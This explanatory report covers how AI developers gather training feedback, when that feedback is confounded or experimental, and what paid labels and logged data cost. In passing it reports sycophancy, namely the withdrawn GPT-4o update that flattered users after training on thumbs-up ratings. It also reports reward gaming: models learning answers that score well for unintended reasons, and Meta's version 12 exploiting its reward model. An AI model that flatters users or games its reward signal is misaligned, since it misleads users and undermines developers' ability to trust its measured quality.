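# Economic incentives and the choice between confounded and experimental feedback in AI training

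## How AI models are trained on feedback

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from text and much of their behaviour from feedback. Feedback here means any judgement of a model's output, by a person or a machine, that a developer uses to train the model or choose between versions of it. Developers can pay people to rate answers, record what users do with answers, run randomized tests on users, have another model judge the answers, or check the results with a computer program. These sources differ in price and in how well they show what effect an answer had. The economic question is whether tight budgets push developers toward the feedback that shows this least well.

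### From predicting text to answering questions

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that is capable but awkward to use. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training a Llama 3.1 model, answers in two sentences that Bush was president and served from January 2001 to January 2009.

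Post-training is everything a developer does to get from the first kind of reply to the second. Usually, people or existing models first write good responses to a large set of prompts (the text a user types), and the developer trains the model to reproduce those responses.

The developer then has the model write its own answers, scores them, and uses the scores as reward signals, adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is called reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores derive from people's judgements. A score provides information about which responses to avoid as well as which to imitate, whereas an example answer only gives the model one response to imitate.

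OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. OpenAI starts with a pretrained base model, trains it on ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources. These signals measure things such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weight given to each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

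The amount of training data has grown quickly. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts with compared responses, and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. Tülu 3, from late 2024, used about a million examples and a million comparisons. Recipes in 2026 often have more branches as well. Several developers train separate specialist models for areas such as code or mathematics, then train one final model to match them all. The specialists still get much of their skill from the same loop of answer, score and update.

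### One training cycle

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of that loop. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

Meta starts each cycle by sampling conversations from real use to serve as prompts. It filters them for privacy and safety, thins out near-duplicates, and limits each character to 3 percent of the sample. Models then write alternative replies to the last message in each conversation. An annotator reads the character's description, the conversation and the replies, and ranks the replies by how engaging they are. Annotators also flag needless refusals and rewrite poor replies.

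A model writes far more answers during training than annotators could ever read, so the developer trains a second model to stand in for them. This is the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a prediction of how good people would find the answer. Most developers fit it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives two answers the scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a person prefers the first is

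1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a probability of one half of being chosen. If their scores are 2 and 1, it gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 0.73. Training then adjusts the scores to better match the annotators' choices. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the annotator picked the other one, in which case the scores have to move further. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a reward score has no natural zero.

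The reward model only approximates the annotators' choices. At Meta, a reward model from December 2024 picked the same reply as the annotators in about 75 percent of comparisons from stored conversations and 65 percent of those from live chats, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

In the last step, the developer has the chat model answer new prompts, scores the answers with the reward model, and changes the chat model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The developer usually subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Without a restraint like this, the model tends to learn to give answers that score well for reasons nobody intended. The developer then releases the updated model to users, draws the next prompts from their conversations, and repeats the cycle.

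One shortcut, a popular 2023 method called direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the model directly on the comparisons. With or without a reward model, the finished model depends on the judgements.

### Where the judgements come from

The annotators in Meta's cycle supply paid labels, which are judgements a developer buys from people it hires to rate or write responses. In a typical case, a contractor reads a question about a sore knee and two draft replies, then marks which reply is better and by how much. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same arrangement in its notice on model training. The model generates several responses to a prompt, and human reviewers evaluate them on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Rating forms may offer five or eight grades of preference, but developers often reduce the result to a choice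 of one answer over the other before training on it.

Logged feedback, which researchers often call observational data, consists of records of ordinary use, so it takes little or no extra effort from anyone. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The system handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor, the company behind it, trains the model on which suggestions users accept and reject. Other products log clicks, copied text and thumbs-up ratings. The signals Meta recorded included whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply.

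A randomized test, or A/B test, assigns users to versions of a product by chance and compares the results. A company that wants to know whether people prefer shorter answers can give shorter answers to a random half of its users and count how many in each half return the next day.

In AI feedback, a model judges the answers. Sometimes it picks the better of two. In other cases it scores an answer against a checklist, called a rubric, and the scores become the reward. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The judging model checks, among other things, whether the answer lists exactly five artifacts, whether each comes from a different culture and period, and whether the descriptions cover their mysterious origins.

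Computers can check some answers automatically, without a human or a model to judge them. If a user asks for a function that sorts dates, a computer can run the code on test cases and record whether it passes. It can also compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Such checks account for much of the recent growth in post-training, especially for models that reason at length or write software. They are less useful for advice, tone or companionship, where developers still need a person's judgement or a model's imitation of it.

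Developers mix these sources. According to Anthropic (2026), the training data for Claude Haiku 5.5 includes public information from the internet, public and private datasets, synthetic data from other models, and user data that came with feedback or bug reports or that users explicitly permitted for training.

### Training a model and deciding whether to release it

A developer can use feedback to train a model or to decide whether to release it. Training requires a judgement of each answer, or at least of a great many answers, so that the model can shift toward the good ones. A release decision requires one judgement of whether the new model is better overall than the one people use now.

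Developers mostly use randomized tests to decide whether to release a new version. A test can show that users of the new version came back more often than users of the old one, but the result is an average over very many conversations and does not show which replies made the difference. Nie and colleagues describe this difficulty mathematically. Their engagement figures are not differentiable, which means they cannot be used to calculate which adjustments to the model would raise them. Meta therefore trained on reward models as stand-ins and kept the engagement figures for testing.

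Those tests typically gave the new model to a random 10 percent of traffic and the current one to another 10 percent, and ran for a week. Meta used two outcome measures, meaning quantities that a developer records as success. Breadth was the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged at all, and depth was the amount of engagement among those who did. Of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch, all but version 12 improved on the baseline. According to the reward model for user traffic, version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual range, but in the randomized test breadth hardly moved and depth fell by 2.9 percent. Meta concluded that training had led the model to produce responses for which the reward model's scores were unreliable.

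The uses sometimes overlap. Meta also ran randomized tests to choose between training methods, and found that one reinforcement learning algorithm gave 1.52 percent more breadth than another. Such tests affect training through the choice of method, without scoring individual answers.

Developers can use logged feedback directly, both to evaluate models and to train them. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it tests a candidate model on a small number of users, and it also used such ratings as a reward signal in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for excessive flattery. Cursor does something similar, but faster, with its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a retrained model as often as every five hours. Cursor measured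 the gain with an A/B test, in which the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

Some applications show a user two answers side by side and ask which is better. Lambert notes that some of them use the choice to train the next model, while others use it only to compare existing models. The two uses look the same to the user.

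### The claim in five premises

The claim about budgets is that pressure to save money shifts AI training toward confounded feedback. It has five premises:

1. The sources of feedback differ in confounding. Feedback is confounded when something that influenced what a person was shown also influenced how they judged it, and experimental when chance, or a known rule unrelated to the rater, decided what each person was shown.
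2. The confounded source is cheaper per item. Once the system for collecting it exists, one more logged click or rating costs a developer less than one more paid label or one more result from a randomized test.
3. Statistical methods do not fully repair the confounding. After correction, some error remains that more data of the same kind will not remove.
4. Developers do not bear the full cost of the errors that result. Part of it falls on users or on other people.
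5. Budget pressure therefore shifts training toward the confounded source.

Learning from logged user feedback predates chatbots. In *Counterfactual Evaluation and Learning from Logged User Feedback*, a talk about search engines, recommender systems and advertising, Swaminathan cited the cost of repeated randomized experiments and proposed learning from the logs of deployed systems instead. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a related case for language models in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, because explicit ratings are expensive to collect, while clicks and copies accumulate in the logs. They add a statistical correction and prove that it removes the bias in this feedback, provided that it correctly estimates two hidden things, whether the user liked an answer and whether the user was inclined to react to it at all. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development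 and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) want developers to state such assumptions openly before drawing conclusions from logs. The fourth and fifth premises concern incentives, specifically who bears the losses from a mistake and how a company responds to prices.

One policy question is whether developers should have to disclose where their training feedback comes from, or meet a standard for it. Disclosure would mean publishing some record of where the feedback came from, who gave it, how those people came to see the output, and how the developer used it. A standard would set conditions on the feedback itself, such as requiring developers to support certain kinds of change with a randomized test. The case for either depends heavily on the fourth premise, because a developer that bore all the losses from its mistakes would already have a reason to buy better feedback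 whenever it was worth the price.

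## What makes feedback confounded or experimental

A user asks a chatbot how to treat a sprained ankle, reads a detailed answer and clicks thumbs-up. The developer knows that this user liked the detailed answer, but not whether they would have liked a terse one. Statisticians use the term "potential outcomes" for the verdicts a person would give on each answer if shown it. The user saw only one answer, so the developer has to infer the other verdict from different people.

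*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) uses *Y*(*x*) for a person's rating of a text *x*. A developer wants the average *Y*(*x*) that would result if everyone in the population read *x*. A log gives the average only for the people who did read it, who may differ from the rest of the population. In the paper's example, people who use hate speech are more likely to open hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on the ratings overestimates how much the population likes hateful text.

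Feedback like this is confounded, because a taste for hateful text influenced both what people saw and how they judged it. With chatbots, this often happens because users choose which model to use. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and then rates its summaries favourably. Feedback is experimental when what each person sees is assigned at random or by a known rule unrelated to the rater, so that the readers of a text differ from everyone else only by chance.

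### The preference formula and its assumptions

When people compare two answers, the potential outcome is which of the two a person would pick. In shorter notation, the Bradley–Terry formula for these choices is

P(first preferred) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reward model's scores for the two answers and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). The formula has no term for the person who is choosing. Developers fit it to whoever happened to compare a given pair and then use the scores to train a model for everyone.

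Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out three assumptions that justify this step:

- **Consistency.** The choice on record is the one the person would make if given that prompt and those two answers. A user who votes before the slower answer has finished loading breaks this assumption, because the log lists an answer the user did not read.
- **Unconfoundedness.** Among people who look the same in the developer's records, what a person saw is unrelated to what they would have said about it.
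- **Positivity.** Every combination the developer wants to learn about had some chance of occurring. If no novice ever sees a detailed answer, no quantity of data will show what novices think of one.

The second assumption fails in their example of medical experts, who both ask for technical answers and prefer them. A reward model trained on the experts' choices learns to score technical language highly whenever a question sounds technical. A patient who pastes in a line from a lab report asks an equally technical question but may want the answer in plain words. Positivity may also fail, since few patients in the data will have asked in such technical terms.

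The formula can fit badly even when all three assumptions hold, because it gives each answer a single score. Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, use the same formula to give each model a single score. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) shows that Arena's comparisons between near-copies are more decisive than one score per model allows. Random assignment does not fix this, because the error is in the formula.

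### How a log can reverse the order

Suppose that a medical chatbot has 1,000 expert users and 1,000 novices, and can answer tersely or in detail. Experts approve of 90 percent of terse answers and 80 percent of detailed ones. Novices are harder to please, and approve of 50 percent of terse answers and 40 percent of detailed ones. Both groups therefore prefer terse answers by ten points. But the chatbot adapts to the way people write, and gives detailed answers to 80 percent of the experts and only 20 percent of the novices. The log then contains these approvals:

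| | Experts | Novices | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answers | 640 of 800 (80%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |
| Terse answers | 180 of 200 (90%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) |

Detailed answers come out ahead by 14 points, although both experts and novices like them less. If the developer had flipped a coin to choose the style each user saw, about 500 experts and 500 novices would have seen each style. Terse answers would then have won 450 + 250 = 700 approvals out of 1,000 (70 percent), and detailed answers 400 + 200 = 600 (60 percent).

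The size of the error depends on two gaps. Experts make up 80 percent of the people who saw detailed answers and 20 percent of those who saw terse ones, a gap of 60 points. Experts' approval rate for any given style is also 40 points higher than novices'. Multiplying the two gaps gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the effect estimated from the log is 24 points too high, at +14 instead of the true −10. The error would still be 24 points with two million users, because it is statistical bias, which does not shrink as more data of the same kind are collected.

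A reward model fitted to the log to predict approval makes the same mistake. It scores detailed answers 0.62 higher than terse ones (σ converts these scores to probabilities), whereas a model fitted to the coin-flip data scores them 0.44 lower. Training on the log would therefore push the chatbot toward the style that both groups like less.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) describes a medical study with the same structure. A less invasive treatment for kidney stones succeeded in 83 percent of patients and open surgery in 78 percent. Yet surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93 percent to 87) and large ones (73 percent to 69). Doctors had mostly given the less invasive treatment to patients with small stones, who tend to recover anyway.

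Bottou and colleagues found a similar reversal in three hours of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Users clicked the second advertisement on a page 7.5 percent of the time when Bing rated the top advertisement as likely to attract clicks, and 6.2 percent when it did not. But when the researchers split the pages in half by Bing's rating of the second advertisement, a highly rated top advertisement went with fewer clicks on the second in both halves. They think the likely explanation is that people who are shopping click more on everything.

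If the medical chatbot's developer had recorded who was an expert, it could compare the styles within each group and average the results, which gives the correct 70 and 60 percent. That works only if expertise is the only confounder. Bottou and colleagues point out that the main problem is confounders nobody knows about. If a coin flip decides which style each user sees, the choice is unrelated to any confounder, so the developer does not need to know what the confounders are.

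### Faults that random assignment can leave in place

Suppose now that the developer does flip the coin, which removes the confounding. The results can still mislead it in four other ways.

One is noise. With only 50 users for each style, detailed answers would beat terse ones by luck about one time in eight. With 1,000 for each, that would almost never happen. If a tenth of users click carelessly, at random, approval falls to 68 percent for terse answers and 59 percent for detailed ones, so the gap narrows but terse answers still lead. Noise matters most when the options are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing a well-chosen 0.003 percent of Arena's votes can change the top of the ranking, and cites a case study in which replacing 10 percent of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

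Selection in who rates is a separate problem, because it arises after people have seen the response. Suppose only half of the readers satisfied with a terse answer rate it, because the rest take what they need and leave, while all other readers give a rating. The developer then counts 350 approvals among 650 ratings of terse answers, or 54 percent, against 60 percent for detailed ones. Terse answers now rank below detailed ones instead of above them, even though a fair coin decided which kind each reader saw.

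Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose quality was 34 percent based on user ratings, but 83 percent in a corrected estimate. This gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. Their own correction worked in simulations when they gave it a rough idea of how often each kind of user responds. Without that information, it missed the true figure by 22 to 33 percentage points, because many combinations of quality and response rate produce the same ratings. Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM*, also model each user's chance of giving feedback. This is meant to correct for which users give feedback, not for which response each user saw.

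The developer may also have chosen the wrong outcome measure. For example, a user may approve of advice about an ankle that doesn't help the ankle recover. Bottou and colleagues warn that a change to Bing can raise revenue per page at the expense of users and advertisers, and a perfectly randomized test measuring revenue per page would record it as a success. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) finds a milder version of this problem on Arena, where visitors often vote on problems for which a preference is a poor guide to correctness.

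Some papers call this fault "confounding". *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a paper about reward models that favour long answers, treats length as a confounding factor. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) uses the term for length, formatting and loading time. In Scale AI's comparisons, an answer won 67 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival, and 20 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. But length is part of the response, not part of how the user came to see it. If people vote for long answers because they are long, random assignment will produce the same result. The problem is that the developer may not want to reward this preference for length. To find out by experiment whether the length itself or the extra content that comes with it wins votes, a developer would have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

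Lastly, a model can change the users it learns from. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives the example of an assistant whose failures drive people away. If 60 percent of users are satisfied and the rest are 30 points less likely to stay, the departures alone raise satisfaction to 68 percent in a later survey of active users, so the assistant appears to have improved.

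People who stay may change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes comparing models whose versions were fixed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The share also rose for individual voters, as far as internet addresses can identify them, so a change in who visits the site does not explain the rise. The most likely cause is that people had grown used to better models. In 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

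Rising standards can then confound comparisons between models. If a developer compares last year's ratings of an old model with this year's ratings of a new one, the date affects both which model people saw and how strictly they judged it, so the new model will look worse than it is. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by measuring it on other pairs of unchanged models in the same month, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer can also avoid the problem by showing both models to the same person at the same time.

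### What chance decided in four hard cases

Most feedback for language models is partly random. Whether it is confounded or experimental depends on which parts are random and what the developer wants to learn from the data.

| Source of feedback | Settled by chance or a known rule | Settled by people or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators who write their own prompts | The sampled responses | The prompt, and which rater judges it |
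| Blind comparisons on a public site | The pair of models and their responses | The prompt, the rater, and whether they vote |
| Two answers inside a chatbot | The responses and at least one model | The user, the conversation, and sometimes the other model |
| Accepted and rejected suggestions | The response, given its context | The user, the context, and often the model |

#### Paid annotators who write their own prompts

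Some papers treat paid labels as experimental without qualification. Wang, Pan and colleagues use "experimental feedback" for data from human annotators and contrast it with clicks, copies and upvotes. Lin and colleagues treat crowdsourced datasets as randomized experiments because the platform assigns texts to annotators at random. That reasoning is sound where assignment is random, whether or not the annotators are paid.

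Texts are not randomly assigned when annotators write the prompts. Lambert reproduces an early Anthropic interface in which an annotator talks to a model and then chooses between two answers. For the first version of ChatGPT, OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked a model-written message at random, sampled several alternatives to it and had trainers rank them. A trainer's tastes shaped the conversation but had no further influence on which alternatives the model produced once the conversation was fixed. The ranking is therefore experimental feedback on which answer suits that trainer in that conversation.

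When trainers judge answers to their own questions, their feedback is not experimental evidence of whether people in general want technical answers to technical questions, since the trainers who ask such questions may be the ones who like such answers. Assigning each conversation to a random trainer would break this link, but it would also change what the developer learns. A developer that wants to please the person asking has good reason to let that person judge. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether different people should write the prompts and judge the answers, so that models do not learn to flatter the prompt's writer. Separating the roles makes long conversations impractical, because the writer cannot continue until somebody else has chosen an answer.

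#### Blind comparisons on a public site

Chatbot Arena randomizes more than most sources do. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that a visitor types any prompt, the site draws two models, and the visitor votes before learning their names. The site draws pairs more often when their order is still uncertain, but the probability of every pair is known, and the site divides each vote by that probability. A vote on a pair that comes up one time in a hundred counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair that comes up one time in ten. Under "a known rule unrelated to the rater", the odds can be unequal as long as they are known and do not depend on who is voting.

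Arena's votes are therefore experimental feedback on which of two models its voters prefer for the questions they bring. A hospital choosing a model for its nurses needs to know which one suits the nurses' questions. *Who Defines "Best"?* finds that model rankings on the site differ substantially by type of prompt, so a different mix of questions could produce a different winner.

The votes are also weak evidence on why a model does better in one category than in another. Arena does not assign prompts to visitors, and people who ask for code may judge any answer differently from people who ask for poems. Researchers also cannot compare different people's votes on the same prompt, because prompts almost never recur across pairs of models, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a release of 128,287 of these comparisons, notes. Positivity therefore fails when the question is how people who ask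 for poems would have judged answers to coding prompts.

#### Two answers inside a chatbot

Lambert describes ChatGPT showing him answers from two test models and asking him to choose. If the company picks both models at random and hides which is which, the choice is experimental feedback about which model's answer that user prefers at that point in the conversation. But the company does not randomize who is using ChatGPT, what they have asked or whether they make a choice.

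The screen can have other faults too. Lambert's two answers were very close in content, which makes the label noisy. *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, makes the same complaint about two answers that differed only in a capital letter. Its author also objects to having to choose when both answers are wrong. This is a fault in the outcome measure, because a forced choice records which answer is better but not that both are bad.

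Scale AI's version randomizes less. Its chat application lets users pick a model and occasionally offers to compare it with another model. Users can skip the comparison only before seeing either answer, so they can't skip it because an answer is bad. But the user chose one of the two models, so people who already like a model are overrepresented among those who judge it. The chosen model also wrote the earlier replies in the conversation.

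Scale AI adds a term to its formula for the model already in the conversation. This removes an advantage that is the same for every such model, but not one that varies between models, as would arise if one model's users were more loyal than another's. The odds of drawing each opponent are also not known exactly, because Scale AI first samples a pool of pairs and then serves whichever ones match the people currently online. The final probabilities therefore differ from the ones it set, so Arena's method of dividing by the probabilities cannot be applied exactly.

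#### Accepted and rejected suggestions

The edits Cursor suggests can be random, even though its records of which ones users accept or reject look like ordinary logged feedback. A language model usually draws each token from a probability distribution, so it may suggest different edits for the same code, and the developer can compute the probability of each.

Suppose the current model, for a given line of code, offers edit A 20 percent of the time and edit B 80 percent. Out of 1,000 suggestions, programmers accept 100 of the 200 A's and 240 of the 800 B's, for an overall rate of 34 percent. The developer is considering a new model that would offer A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. To predict its acceptance rate without releasing it, the developer can weight each accepted A by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and each accepted B by 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The weighted acceptances total 300 + 120 = 420 out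 of 1,000, so the predicted rate is 42 percent.

Bottou and colleagues tested this kind of calculation on Bing. They multiplied the threshold score an advertisement needed for a prominent place by a random factor, and collected 22 million result pages over five weeks. They used these pages to estimate what lower thresholds would do. The estimates closely matched the results from a second group of pages, on which Bing had lowered the thresholds by about 18 percent.

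Their random factor was a single number, whereas a suggestion of several hundred tokens is one of an immense number of possible texts, each with a tiny probability. The weights can then become so uneven that a few records dominate the total. If an editor always shows the most likely suggestion, positivity fails because there are no alternatives to learn from.

The sampling must also be unrelated to the user once the developer has accounted for the recorded context. Jin and Syrgkanis need this condition to prove that a randomized experiment and replayed model outputs are together enough to measure how good each model is. They consider it natural for a system that answers a single request and keeps no memory of the user, but say it generally fails over several rounds, because the user's earlier reactions affect what the model produces next. It would also fail if a code editor adapted its suggestions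 to a programmer's history and left that history out of the log. Even when the condition holds, only the response is random, not the choice of model. A programmer who picks a model and works on easy code will accept more of its edits, so acceptance rates for two models remain confounded when users choose which one to use.

#### One dataset, two questions

The same feedback can therefore be experimental for one question and confounded for another. Meta's week-long randomized tests provide experimental feedback on whether a new model brings people back more often than the current one. Suppose Meta used the same records to study whether longer replies bring people back. Meta randomly assigned each user a model, but it did not randomize the length of replies within each group. Talkative users may get longer replies and may also be the ones who would have returned anyway. To test the effect of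 length experimentally, Meta would have to randomize reply length too.

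## What paid labels and logged user data cost

The argument that tight budgets push developers toward confounded feedback holds only if that feedback is cheaper. Comparing a seemingly free logged thumbs-up with a one-dollar paid label leaves out much of what a developer spends on each.

Paid labels and logged user data have the same five kinds of cost. The fixed cost is what a developer spends before the first judgement arrives, for instance on writing instructions for annotators or building a system that records clicks. The marginal cost is the price of each additional judgement. Quality control means checking judgements and throwing out the bad ones. Delay matters because labels describe a particular model's answers, and the developer may have replaced that model by the time the labels arrive. Legal exposure is the risk of a fine, a lawsuit or a contract dispute.

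The first three can go into one formula. A developer that wants *n* judgements good enough to train on pays roughly

total cost = *F* + *n*(*m* + *q*) / *u*

where *F* is the fixed cost, *m* the marginal cost of a raw record, *q* the cost of checking it, and *u* the share of records that pass the check. If half the records fail, each usable judgement costs twice as much as a raw one.

### What developers pay for a label

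Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, whereas one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) quote an earlier figure of $0.67 for a human preference, and they paid $0.0011 for each one from GPT-4o in February 2025. Human labour costs about the same from year to year, while models get cheaper and better at judging.

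Developers usually buy human labels in bulk. In Lambert's account, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches for six weeks. The buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks working out what the instructions should say, so the buyer throws away more of the early batches than of the later ones. Buyers have to book people with scarce skills, such as mathematics and coding, weeks in advance. If the training system isn't ready when the labels arrive, they often become outdated. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels they never used in a final model.

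Most of the legal risk in these deals concerns the contract. Some vendors have delivered only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, and the standard terms often forbid the buyer from openly releasing what it makes from the data.

A developer with its own annotators can pay much less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how Skywork AI collected comparisons to train reward models. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair of answers, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. But the team produced only 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the work took about nine months. At that pace, 100,000 labels would take 33 to 50 weeks. Several of the paper's authors also helped label without pay, so a company that had to pay everyone would probably spend more.

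### Why prices vary so much

The cost of a paid label depends mostly on hourly pay and the time each judgement takes. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, found a median wage of $15 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeats a Bloomberg report from October that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120. A judgement that takes three minutes at $15 an hour costs 75 cents, while one that takes a lawyer fifteen minutes at $400 an hour costs $100.

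Pay also varies within a profession. *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the job board AITraining.jobs, gives the median rate that each platform advertised as of December 4, 2026. For law, the medians ranged from $20 to $141 an hour, and for medicine and nursing from $37 to $180. Part of this gap reflects where the platforms hire, but even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for a typical kind of work.

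These rates are what workers earn, and the developer also pays the company that finds and manages them. For a small project in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid six annotators £234 in total. They also paid a fee of £77.92, about a third of those wages, to Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. A vendor that also trains workers and checks their output would need a larger margin to cover those costs.

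The cost of labelling an item also depends on how many people rate it. Hakimi and colleagues spent $416 on labels for 5,000 social media comments, or 8.3 cents per comment. Three or six people judged some of the comments, so the total was about 8,150 judgements at 5 cents each. Three raters for every comment would have cost about 15 cents per comment. Extra raters let a developer measure agreement and settle disputes by majority vote, which is useful when people disagree as often as these raters did. On the comments that three people judged, agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

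Annotator training and tools also raise the price of labels, but they can make the labels more useful. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of answers under different conditions, then used each set to improve a reward model that scored 71.0 on average across several benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose to 71.4. With notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain, it rose to 72.1. With a detailed protocol, search engines and help from frontier models, it rose to 74.2. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, however, 87 percent of workers said they were regularly given tasks that they had not been adequately trained for.

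### What cheaper labels lost in one study

Hakimi and colleagues tested whether AI labels could replace human ones for detecting hostility toward immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. Their six annotators labelled 5,000 comments. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments in the pool for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. The annotators and the model answered the same two questions: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays them negatively.

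The researchers then trained four small language models on the labels to classify comments. They tested these classifiers on comments that several people had labelled and scored them from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to the hostile and non-hostile categories. With 3,800 labels from each source, the scores were similar. One classifier scored 0.034 higher when trained on GPT-5.2's labels, and the difference was at most 0.004 for the other three.

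The human labels cost $316, more than ten times as much as GPT-5.2's. The low price of GPT-5.2's labels also let the researchers use many more of them. With 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four classifiers beat the versions trained on 3,800 human labels by 0.024 to 0.045, and the fourth did worse by 0.022.

Classifiers trained on the cheaper labels were more confident when they were wrong, which these scores don't measure. Depending on the classifier, they made 11 to 30 percent of their errors with more than 90 percent confidence, compared with 2 to 14 percent for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderation team that sends only uncertain cases to a person would therefore catch fewer of the mistakes.

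GPT-5.2 also labeled comments about border control hostile more often than people did, by 49 percentage points. This is bias, so buying more labels from the same model would not reduce it. It hardly affected the overall scores, but it would matter to someone arguing about border policy on a site that used the classifier.

The wording of the instructions also affected quality. GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2 percent of the comments as hostile when the researchers asked it one broad question, and 21.8 percent when they asked it two specific ones. They could tell that the lower figure was closer to people's judgements only because they had paid people to label some of the comments.

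The study covers one task in one language, but the pattern matches Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Liu and colleagues found larger losses when models judged chatbot answers. Models alone agreed with carefully checked human labels 75 percent of the time on objective questions and 63 percent on subjective ones. Agreement rose to 93 and 84 percent when the researchers added human review and gave the models similar examples labelled by humans.

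In logged data, a user's tastes can influence both the answer and its rating. AI feedback avoids this problem because the developer chooses which answers the model rates. But users may disagree with the model's ratings.

### Why logged feedback is not free

Once a product has a thumbs-up button, recording one more click costs almost nothing. The conversation around it also takes little storage. A thousand words of text take up about 6 kilobytes, so 100,000 conversations of that length would fit in about 600 megabytes. The developer spends its money on building the system, finding the useful records and protecting the privacy of the people in them.

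#### Finding the useful records

Users rate very few answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users rated about 200 responses, which came to 0.6 percent of turns and 2 percent of conversations. At that rate, an AI developer needs about 17 million responses to collect 100,000 ratings. To log feedback on that scale, the developer must first have a product with many users, which money cannot quickly buy.

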